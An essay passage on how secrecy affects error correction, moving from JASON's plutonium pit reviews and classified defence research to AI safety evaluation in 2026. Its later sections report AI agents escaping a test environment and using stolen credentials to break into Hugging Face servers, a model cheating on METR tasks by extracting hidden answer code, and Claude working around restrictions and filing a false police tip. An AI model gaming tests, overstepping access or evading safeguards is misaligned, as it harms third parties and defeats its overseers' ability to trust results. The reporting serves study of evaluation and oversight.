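Sponsors can also stop asking for advice. In April 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with the JASON advisory panel (Aftergood 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). The NNSA kept the group running with a short contract until Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement.

### How long plutonium lasts

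JASON's best-documented review concerned *pits*, the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. Plutonium's radioactive decay damages its crystal structure and creates tiny helium bubbles in the metal. If that eventually made warheads unreliable, the government would need a large new pit factory, because its old one in Colorado had closed in 1989. The Arms Control Association puts the earlier estimate of a pit's life at 45 to 60 years.

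Los Alamos and Livermore spent five years studying how long plutonium pits last. They reanalyzed old nuclear tests of pits of different ages, measured aged plutonium, and aged some samples quickly by adding plutonium-238, which decays much faster. Congress required an outside review, and the NNSA assigned it to JASON with six questions, including whether the laboratories had a scientifically defensible lifetime for each type of pit. JASON's members heard briefings from July 2004 to June 2006, including a follow-up on the statistics.

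The statistics mattered because of how the laboratories defined a lifetime. A warhead has a margin, M, the amount by which its performance exceeds the minimum it needs. It passes as long as M is larger than the total uncertainty, U. If aging reduces the margin by a well-known amount S each year, the lifetime is:

T = (M − U) / S

with M and U measured when the pit is new. Take a warhead with a margin of 2, an uncertainty of 1 and a loss of 0.01 a year, in arbitrary units. It lasts 100 years, and raising the uncertainty to 1.1 shortens this to 90. A warhead with a margin of only 1.2 and a loss of 0.002 a year also lasts 100 years by the formula, but the same change in uncertainty cuts its life to 50. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, the public version of JASON's report, warned that for low-margin warheads different ways of handling errors would give different answers.

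The laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON put the minimum at more than 100 years for most types and said that fixes were proposed or under way for the rest. The NNSA announced both results in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006). The two answers are compatible, since both are minimums. They also rest on the same evidence, because JASON reviewed the laboratories' data and calculations and made no measurements of its own. JASON told the laboratories to have several of the estimates peer reviewed within weeks, and they had largely done so by the time JASON's report came out.

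JASON's review affected a very expensive decision about whether to build a large pit factory. Los Alamos said in a statement, reproduced by the New Mexico disarmament group LASG, that later aging results reaffirmed the government's decision not to build one. But JASON could not make anyone follow its advice on research. When it reviewed pit aging again in 2019, it found that the laboratories had made progress but that studies of aging had not been "sufficiently prioritized over the past decade."

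The 2019 review also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. A Senate committee had asked for a full assessment, but NNSA (2020) told senators that this was too much for one summer and that it had agreed with JASON and the committee's staff to begin with a short update. One of the two questions JASON received was what could be done about aging "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability," which took new production for granted. JASON saw no impending problem but urged the government to restart production as quickly as possible, because building factories takes so long that some warheads would contain eighty-year-old pits even in the best case. This argument is reasonable, and JASON might have made it whatever the wording. But nobody had asked JASON whether aging made the factories necessary, and Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging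 Slowly’* that the NNSA later used JASON's letter as part of its case for them.

Congress ordered another study, which JASON finished in March 2026. When an advocacy group requested the unclassified summary, the NNSA released it with every word blacked out. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) asked whether the agency was suppressing science that undercut its plans to make pits. On August 7 the NNSA published the summary, but not the full report. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reported that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that present weapons performance was not in question. It also supported building the capacity to make pits in case of later problems. It described some of the statistical work on old data as difficult and risky, and called for rigorous external peer review before anyone based major decisions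 on that work.

### Classified journals and conferences

Secret programs also publish for their own staff. The NSA started a technical journal in 1956, the Pentagon's research agency later sponsored a classified *Journal of Defense Research*, and the weapons laboratories hold closed conferences on warhead design. A cleared scientist can use these to reach colleagues at other sites, and the written record may outlast the project.

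Classified journals reproduce part of open review, but only among people with the right clearance. Material from a compartment cannot appear in a journal whose readers are not on that compartment's access list, so the most restricted work benefits least. The editors usually work for the agencies that pay for the research.

There is very little evidence on how good these papers are. In a 2023 editorial in *Physics in Perspective*, Joseph Martin, Robert Naylor and Richard Staley wrote that secret science probably rivals every other major sector of research in hours worked, but that few historians have clearances and those who do are restricted in what they can print. The NSA has released many old articles from its journals, which specialists could check for errors, although the articles it chose to release may not be typical.

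### The physicists' study of beam weapons

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, tried a different arrangement during the debate over Reagan's missile defense program. It appointed its own panel to study whether lasers and particle beams could destroy missiles. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories chaired the panel. Its members received clearances and secret briefings, and the society published their report in April 1987 after officials had checked it for classified material. The panel concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research to find out whether beam weapons could work.

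Weapons scientists attacked the report within weeks. Kim Holmes of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, collected their charges in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987). Lowell Wood of Livermore and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos said the errors were as large as a factor of 100 and always made missile defense look harder than it was.

| Subject | What the panel wrote, according to its critics | What the critics answered |
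|---|---|---|
| Chemical lasers | At least 100 times too weak | About 10 times too weak |
| Excimer lasers, which use ultraviolet light | Need one billion watts | Need six million watts |
| Faster-burning Soviet rockets | Can escape particle beams by burning out at 60 miles | Still exposed, because beams reach down to 70 miles and warheads separate at 90 |
| Spinning the missile to spread the heat | An effective defense | Adds weight and requires a redesign, for very little gain |

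Publication helped the critics make their case. Wood and Canavan argued that the report's own formulas gave the lower figure for excimer lasers, and that its summary contradicted the main text. Anyone with the report and the right training could check both claims. Readers could not check the dispute over chemical lasers this way, because it depended partly on government tests.

The critics had their own interests. Wood was one of the two main promoters of the X-ray laser. He and Canavan also complained that peer review was inadequate, although the society had appointed a separate committee to review the text. Frederick Seitz, who had led the 1970 attack on needless secrecy, called the report seriously flawed. His best point was that the society's council had opposed deploying any missile defense soon, even though the panel had not studied interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them.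 He called the council's actions political as well as scientific.

No country has since deployed a space-based beam weapon that can stop a missile attack, so the panel's caution looks justified. This does not show who was right about each number, and the program also lost funding and urgency when the Cold War ended.

The four arrangements differ mainly in who controls the answer.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewers | Who sets the question | Who may publish | Who can suppress the answer |
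|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratories | Laboratory managers, often case by case | The laboratories or the NNSA | The NNSA | Laboratory managers and the NNSA |
| JASON | JASON | The sponsor, usually after discussion with JASON, and sometimes Congress | The sponsor | The sponsor |
| Classified journals | Editors, usually within the agency | The paper's author | The agency, to cleared readers | The agency |
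| Physical Society panel | The society | The society | The society, after a secrecy check | The government, for classified parts |

In three of the four cases, an agency with a stake in the program can keep an unfavorable review from the public. The physicists escaped most of this control because their publisher and salaries did not depend on the missile defense program. But they needed the government's permission to see secret data, and the government could have refused if it expected an unfavorable review.

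### Secrecy as shelter for risky ideas

Secrecy makes review harder, but some scholars think it can also improve research. In *Secret Innovation* (2024), Joseph and Poznansky asked why intelligence and defense agencies have produced satellites, autonomous robots and new kinds of batteries even though they discourage their staff from sharing ideas.

They built a formal model of a researcher with a risky idea and a manager who must approve it. A pilot study has a political cost, k, because it might waste money or hurt someone. Deploying the finished product has another cost, c. Whoever makes a decision bears its full cost, and the other person bears only a fraction, x. The pilot has a probability λ of giving a result good enough to persuade the manager, and in that case the product is worth B, on average, to each of them. In an open agency the manager has to approve the pilot, and refuses when:

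λ(B − c) < k

In a secret agency the researcher can run the pilot without telling the manager and ask for approval only if it succeeds. The manager then bears most of the cost of deployment, so the researcher goes ahead when:

λ(B − xc) > k

Suppose the pilot has a 10 percent chance of success, B is 20, c is 10, x is 0.2 and k is 1.5. The manager expects a gain of 1.0 from the pilot, which is less than its cost of 1.5, and refuses. The researcher expects a gain of 1.8 and goes ahead, although both have the same costs. The manager also comes out ahead, because the expected gain is still 1.0 and the manager bears only 0.3 of the 1.5 cost. A manager who asked about the pilot would have to stop it or take responsibility for it at a loss, so the manager does better by not asking.

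The manager learns the result only from the researcher, who may misreport it. Joseph and Poznansky calculated that, for the researcher always to report honestly, a fraction x of the cost of a bad deployment must matter as much to the researcher as the whole cost does to the manager. In the example, the researcher must care five times as much as the manager about that cost. But the researcher's expected gain then falls from 1.8 to 1.0, and the pilot is no longer worthwhile unless the researcher also cares less than the manager about any harm the pilot does. Joseph and Poznansky call researchers who meet both conditions "unscrupulous patriots". They found that managers could reasonably trust researchers who fit the description less exactly, but would sometimes be deceived.

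Joseph and Poznansky illustrated their model with CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite program, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to develop mind control. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it operates. They also predict that researchers will end a secret project when the pilot suggests it will fail. But the people running Stargate kept it going for more than two decades, despite a critical review from the National Research Council.

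The model supports a fairly narrow kind of secrecy, which protects a new idea from the researcher's superiors during early trials. Joseph and Poznansky expect even secretive agencies to share more widely as a project advances. University professors already have much of this protection, since they can usually try out a strange idea before telling anyone and then publish what they find. Seitz's task force had instead wanted early research to be open, with restrictions near the final blueprint.

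### When scientists share less

In computer simulations published in 2007 and 2010, the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman found another possible benefit of sharing less. Each simulated scientist chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. The scientists test whichever method they currently think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

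In Zollman's model, only tests of the new method provide information, so if a run of bad luck convinces every scientist that it is worse, they all stop testing it and never discover the mistake. When everyone sees every result, the whole group can be discouraged at once. When each scientist hears from only a couple of neighbors, some are likely to keep testing long enough to learn that the new method is better. Sparsely connected groups were slower but picked the better method more often.

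In 1954 a large American study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. Although the 1954 study was openly published, its mistake held back the field for about thirty years.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested a wider range of settings in 2017 and found that sharing less helped only when the problem was very hard, with few scientists, few trials at a time and almost no difference between the methods. Elsewhere, groups that shared everything were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner. Difficulty matters because chance can hide a small difference between methods. If the old method works 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, a batch of 1,000 trials of the new method will have fewer than 500 successes,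 and so look worse, about 46 percent of the time. If the new method works 55 percent of the time, this happens less than once in 1,000 batches.

Some classified work falls in the difficult range because the teams are small and each test is expensive, but compartments are a poor way to get the benefit Zollman found in sharing less. In his simulation, scientists always pass accurate results to someone, whereas a scientist in a sealed compartment who starts out doubting the new method will never test it or hear from anyone who has. Nobody in the simulation misreads an instrument or hides a failure, so it cannot show whether sharing less helps people find such errors. Los Alamos and Livermore have a better way to avoid agreeing too soon, which is to keep different design methods and still review each other's results.

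### Whether secrecy gets worse with time

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who had directed an industrial research laboratory, made the best-known argument that secrecy hinders error correction in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*. He separated ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, Kantrowitz thought, the dispute almost always becomes a political fight that the stronger side wins.

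This describes well what happened after Chernobyl, when a council led by the head of the institute that had supervised the reactor blamed the operators. It also suggests that JASON and the rival laboratories should handle ordinary errors much better than errors their sponsor is attached to, because the sponsor can bury an unwelcome report. The army's electric gun is a counterexample, although the Pentagon had asked for that answer.

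Kantrowitz admitted that secrecy works well for a while. When a country suddenly imposes it in an emergency, its scientists still have the habits of open research, and the emergency discourages them from abusing secrecy. Over the years, in his view, people learn to use secrecy to hide waste and protect their positions, and the organization declines. He believed the Second World War would have gone quite differently for the United States if the country had entered it with a mature system of secrecy.

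The NSA had objected that a handful of academic cryptographers might alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz replied that if a few outsiders could find weaknesses that foreign secret agencies had missed, they might also find some that the NSA had missed. Outsiders later published attacks on Skipjack that fit this reasoning, though none broke the full cipher.

Kantrowitz offered few examples and little evidence of the decline. One critic accepted that secrecy does harm but saw no sign that the harm keeps growing. The NSA and the large defense contractors have done secret work for decades, and they did not look obviously worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The critic thought it was up to Kantrowitz's side to separate the effect of secrecy from that of larger budgets and other changes. If the harm stays constant, a government can keep a program secret for as long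 as the benefits are larger, but if the harm grows, every secret program should eventually open up.

The Navy's torpedo station at Newport fits Kantrowitz's account, since it did poor work after nearly twenty years of secrecy, but it also had a monopoly, which could also explain this. The weapons laboratories do not fit, because they strengthened their peer review after 1992 despite having worked in secret since the 1940s and 1950s. A member of Seitz's task force had expected American weapons research to be close to mediocre by 1980. The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, first flew in 1981, and it was developed in one of the special access programs that the task force had criticized. One aircraft is weak evidence about a whole system, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady decline.

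## How errors in AI safety research are found today

Kantrowitz contrasted secret projects with open science, in which critics could attack anyone's mistakes. AI safety research, which studies whether AI systems are dangerous, how they fail and whether their safeguards hold, is only partly open in this sense. Its papers are mostly public, but the strongest models and the records of what they do belong to a few companies. If a government classified this research, the effect would depend on who finds mistakes now and what they need to see to find them.

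### Five corrections from 2026

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. It tests ability, not safety, but how dangerous a model could be depends partly on what it can do. Epoch released a second version in June 2026 after an AI-assisted review of the first. According to Tech Jack Solutions, about 42 percent of the original problems contained errors serious enough to need correction or removal. If all of those errors had made the official answers wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58 percent. The real effect was probably smaller, because the official answer to a flawed problem can still be right. Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that companies can't train their models on them, which left few outsiders able to check them, and some of the errors lasted nineteen months.

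Another author, Venelin Videnov, took one day to find an error in a preprint. In *I Found a Bug in My Own Paper* (2026), Videnov withdrew the claim that people and AI models share a "universal failure" on dilemmas in which the rational choice is to betray the other side. Eleven people and more than twenty models had all scored exactly 0.150, but that number was a placeholder, not a result. A careful reader might have distrusted so many identical scores but would have needed the code to explain them. The preprint was obscure, so little depended on it.

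In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published an estimate of the *time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and told readers not to rely on it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

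Someone who saw only the first figure would have had little reason to doubt it. METR's staff could investigate because OpenAI had given them the model and its raw *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem.

The other two corrections concern Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used one of its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly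 speed up AI research without fully automating it.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)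 that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it misled readers by leaving out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company had been.

| Published result | Problem | Who found it | Time to correction | What the finder needed |
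|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Errors in about 42% of problems | Epoch AI, its author | Up to 19 months | The private problems and answers |
| Videnov's "universal failure" | A placeholder taken for data | Videnov | 1 day | The code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Estimates from 11 to over 270 hours | METR, its author | None, since METR published the warning with the figure | The model and its chain of thought |
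| Anthropic's February risk report | Weak survey, gaps in the argument | METR | About 3 months | Unpublished passages and answers from staff |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Uncertainty left out | METR | Under 3 months | The private version |

### Tests that reached real systems

Testers have also been wrong about whether their tests were isolated from the outside world. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, models that take actions on a computer, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. By early August both OpenAI and Anthropic had said that their models had hacked real organizations and websites during routine safety testing, according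 to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

One of the companies that ran such tests, Irregular, traced its part of the problem to a single evaluation scenario. Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had fixed the scenario before the first public disclosure, but had waited to publish its own account until all the customers concerned had commented publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes." This silence, which no law required, delayed the last step of error correction, since any other testing company with a similar scenario also had to wait for the details.

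Claude's false tip to the police shows how long an error can go unnoticed. On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's October story describes one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had the tip but no way of knowing that an AI model had written it during a company's own work. Anthropic could have identified it from its records but was slow to find it. The company called the overall impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live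 internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Audits and replications of AI papers

Systematic checks of AI papers give only a rough idea of how common errors are in safety research, since most of them cover AI research in general, of which safety research is a small part. *To Err Is Human*, an AI-assisted check of 2,500 published papers, found that the average number of mistakes per paper had risen over time. For one conference, the rise remained when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices do not explain it. The share of papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake also rose.

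*RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published machine learning results. The strongest agent reproduced 41 percent of papers that had released their code, data and *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its rate fell to 27 percent for papers without weights, where it had to train the model first, and to 12 percent for papers without code. Even with code, data and weights, every agent failed on most papers, so many of the failures must be the agents' own. Better agents would presumably raise all three rates, but the gap between 41 and 12 percent suggests how much harder a paper is to check without its code.

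*PaperDoctor* (2026) used an AI system to turn the experimental claims in 40 papers into plans for rerunning the experiments. The system never got as far as running a command for 47 percent of the plans, usually because the paper's files did not explain how to run them. For papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had singled out for presentation, 132 of 167 plans ran, and 19 of those matched the published number. For papers written by AI, only 18 of 86 plans ran, but 13 of those matched. Across all plans, the match rates were 11 percent for the ICML papers and 15 percent for the AI-written ones. A mismatch does not prove that the paper was wrong, because the system may have misread the instructions.

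*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) shows that a failed first attempt at replication can be misleading. Its researchers rebuilt reported AI incidents as simulations and ran five models through them. In the main runs, the models repeated the reported harm in 57 of 108 simulations. The researchers then diagnosed the 51 failures, tried older models, and corrected simulations that had left out details from the report, which reproduced 39 more and brought the total to 89 percent. Rerunning failures until they succeed raises the rate, but the researchers allowed only changes that fitted the original report and made the same changes to their control runs. A simulation can show that models are capable of what a report describes, but not that the incident happened that way.

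*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a study of how AI research and peer review influence each other, cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on papers produced by AI systems, half of which had hidden flaws in their methods. Auditors who saw only the manuscript judged 53.7 percent of cases correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With the working files, such as records of what the system had run, accuracy rose to 81.5 percent. If this holds for research by people, a paper published without its files helps outside readers find errors much less than it appears to.

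Few researchers try to refute each other's results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says, based on experience and earlier literature rather than a count, that independent replication is uncommon in AI and that overturning a published result brings little reward. It proposes that safety researchers treat every claim as provisional until a hostile team has tried to refute it, and that the field reward such attempts as highly as original discoveries. The paper's description fits the five corrections, in which researchers mostly checked their own work or a company invited METR to look.

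Some tests are misleading even when their code is correct. Replication would not reveal this, because a test that measures the wrong thing will give the same wrong answer every time. According to Tom's Guide's *AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds*, researchers at Berkeley and Oxford advised developers to define exactly what each test measures, report uncertainty and analyze why a model fails.

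### More papers for the same readers

Open review also has fewer readers available for each paper. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, limited each submitter to two a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), its staff called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

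If the same readers have twice as many papers to cover, a paper that would have had ten careful readers gets five. If each reader has a 5 percent chance of noticing a given flaw, the chance that anyone notices it falls from 40 to 23 percent. The cap might help a little by discouraging hasty papers, but it could also delay a careful critic who has already posted two papers that month.

AI reviewers could make up some of the shortfall, as Litvak's planted-error test suggested, but authors can learn to fool them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of fabricated papers in setups designed to deceive them. Secret laboratories would have less of this problem, because their staff have no reason to flood colleagues with papers.

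### What companies already keep closed

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Outside researchers can't test a model without access to it. They can question the reasoning in a company's report about it, but they depend on the company for the evidence.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff roughly the access its own risk teams have, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors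 and some was commercially sensitive. It can't veto METR's publications, and its redactions must fall into narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are much better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

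A company can still withhold most of the evidence when it lets evaluators publish their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, but outside specialists who might interpret it better cannot see it.

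Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argued in September that the evidence matters more than the verdict (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra wrote that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators simply to verify companies' claims. Cotra said outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view, which would also show them which evaluators are good. Cotra acknowledged that METR had not fully met this standard, since its report on the break-in left out its prompts and code. The argument is more persuasive because it asks for more scrutiny of Cotra's own colleagues.

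OpenAI began a more limited program in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

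Apollo soon used that right. In early December it said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that it might be unable to reach a conclusion, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). The Pentagon had a similar power over JASON's studies.

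NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who thought the program fell far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it missed the promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

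### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). On October 9, the company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

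The researchers gave a different account, according to ABC News. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, they said they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

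Neither side has published the material in question, so outsiders can't judge whether it was sensitive or whether the three broke a clear rule. OpenAI could be right that they did, and a company that gives outsiders access has good reason to control what information leaves by other routes. Even so, colleagues who are unsure what they are allowed to share may now tell evaluators less, though it is unknown whether this has happened.

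### Who found the mistakes

A classified government project would, by default, exclude everyone who made these five corrections. Epoch AI, METR and Videnov all work outside government and the companies that build the strongest models. But Epoch and Videnov were correcting their own work, as METR was with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a secret project might never have used that work. Outsiders corrected a developer's claims about its own models only in the two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic had shown the reviewers unpublished evidence in both cases, and a government could do the same by giving them security clearances.

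Two out of five is 40 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 85 percent, and that range assumes a random sample. The five cases include only errors that became public, so they leave out any that staff at Anthropic or OpenAI caught before publication and any that nobody outside could see. Both companies could fill this gap by reporting how many errors their staff have found in safety evaluations and how long each one lasted.

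## What classification would do to safety research in a government AI project

METR's staff could correct Anthropic's risk reports because the company let them read unpublished evidence. In a classified government project, officials would decide who could read such evidence, and a reviewer who disclosed it without permission could go to prison. Several people have proposed such a project, and by late 2026 the American government was already keeping some of its dealings with AI companies secret.

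### Proposals for a central project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes this recommendation and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy off course, partly because nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a general-purpose capability to the public. Releasing a model also lets a great many users run into faults that the staff of a secret project would have to find on their own.

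Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, planned such a project in more detail in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data center builders. They think private companies may soon build *superintelligence*, AI that is far more capable than people at all tasks, and that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Their project would do its work in new, heavily guarded data centers. It would also assess how well people can control the systems, though they want this balanced against "an imperative for speed". They blacked out parts of the public version, including some of their account of the project's purpose, so outside readers can't fully judge whether the safety plans fit that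 purpose.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists and proposed seven features to reduce the danger if it does. Several concern errors directly, such as a formal channel for staff to dissent and a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of a new model.

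### Where matters stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 the American government had not taken over an AI company or started a central project. In June, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicted that government control would tighten gradually, from voluntary testing to government permission for some releases and then to classified development inside private companies. A model with alarming hacking or biological abilities, or a Chinese breakthrough, could speed this up.

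Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that an order Donald Trump signed in June asks companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outside specialists can't find mistakes in an unpublished framework, whether or not it is classified.

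At the end of September the White House announced another order and an agreement with the industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*).

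Commentators disagree about whether the government should go further and take control of AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answers that people have made the same argument for central control in every major technological revolution.

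Officials already do some of this work in secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the risk to encryption.

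That risk led to the closest thing so far to classified AI research in private companies. Over the summer and fall, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said all three companies had paused the work at the NSA's request. The agency was considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry and to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

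One of the two sources said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. They would then be unable to correct results they understand better than anyone else.

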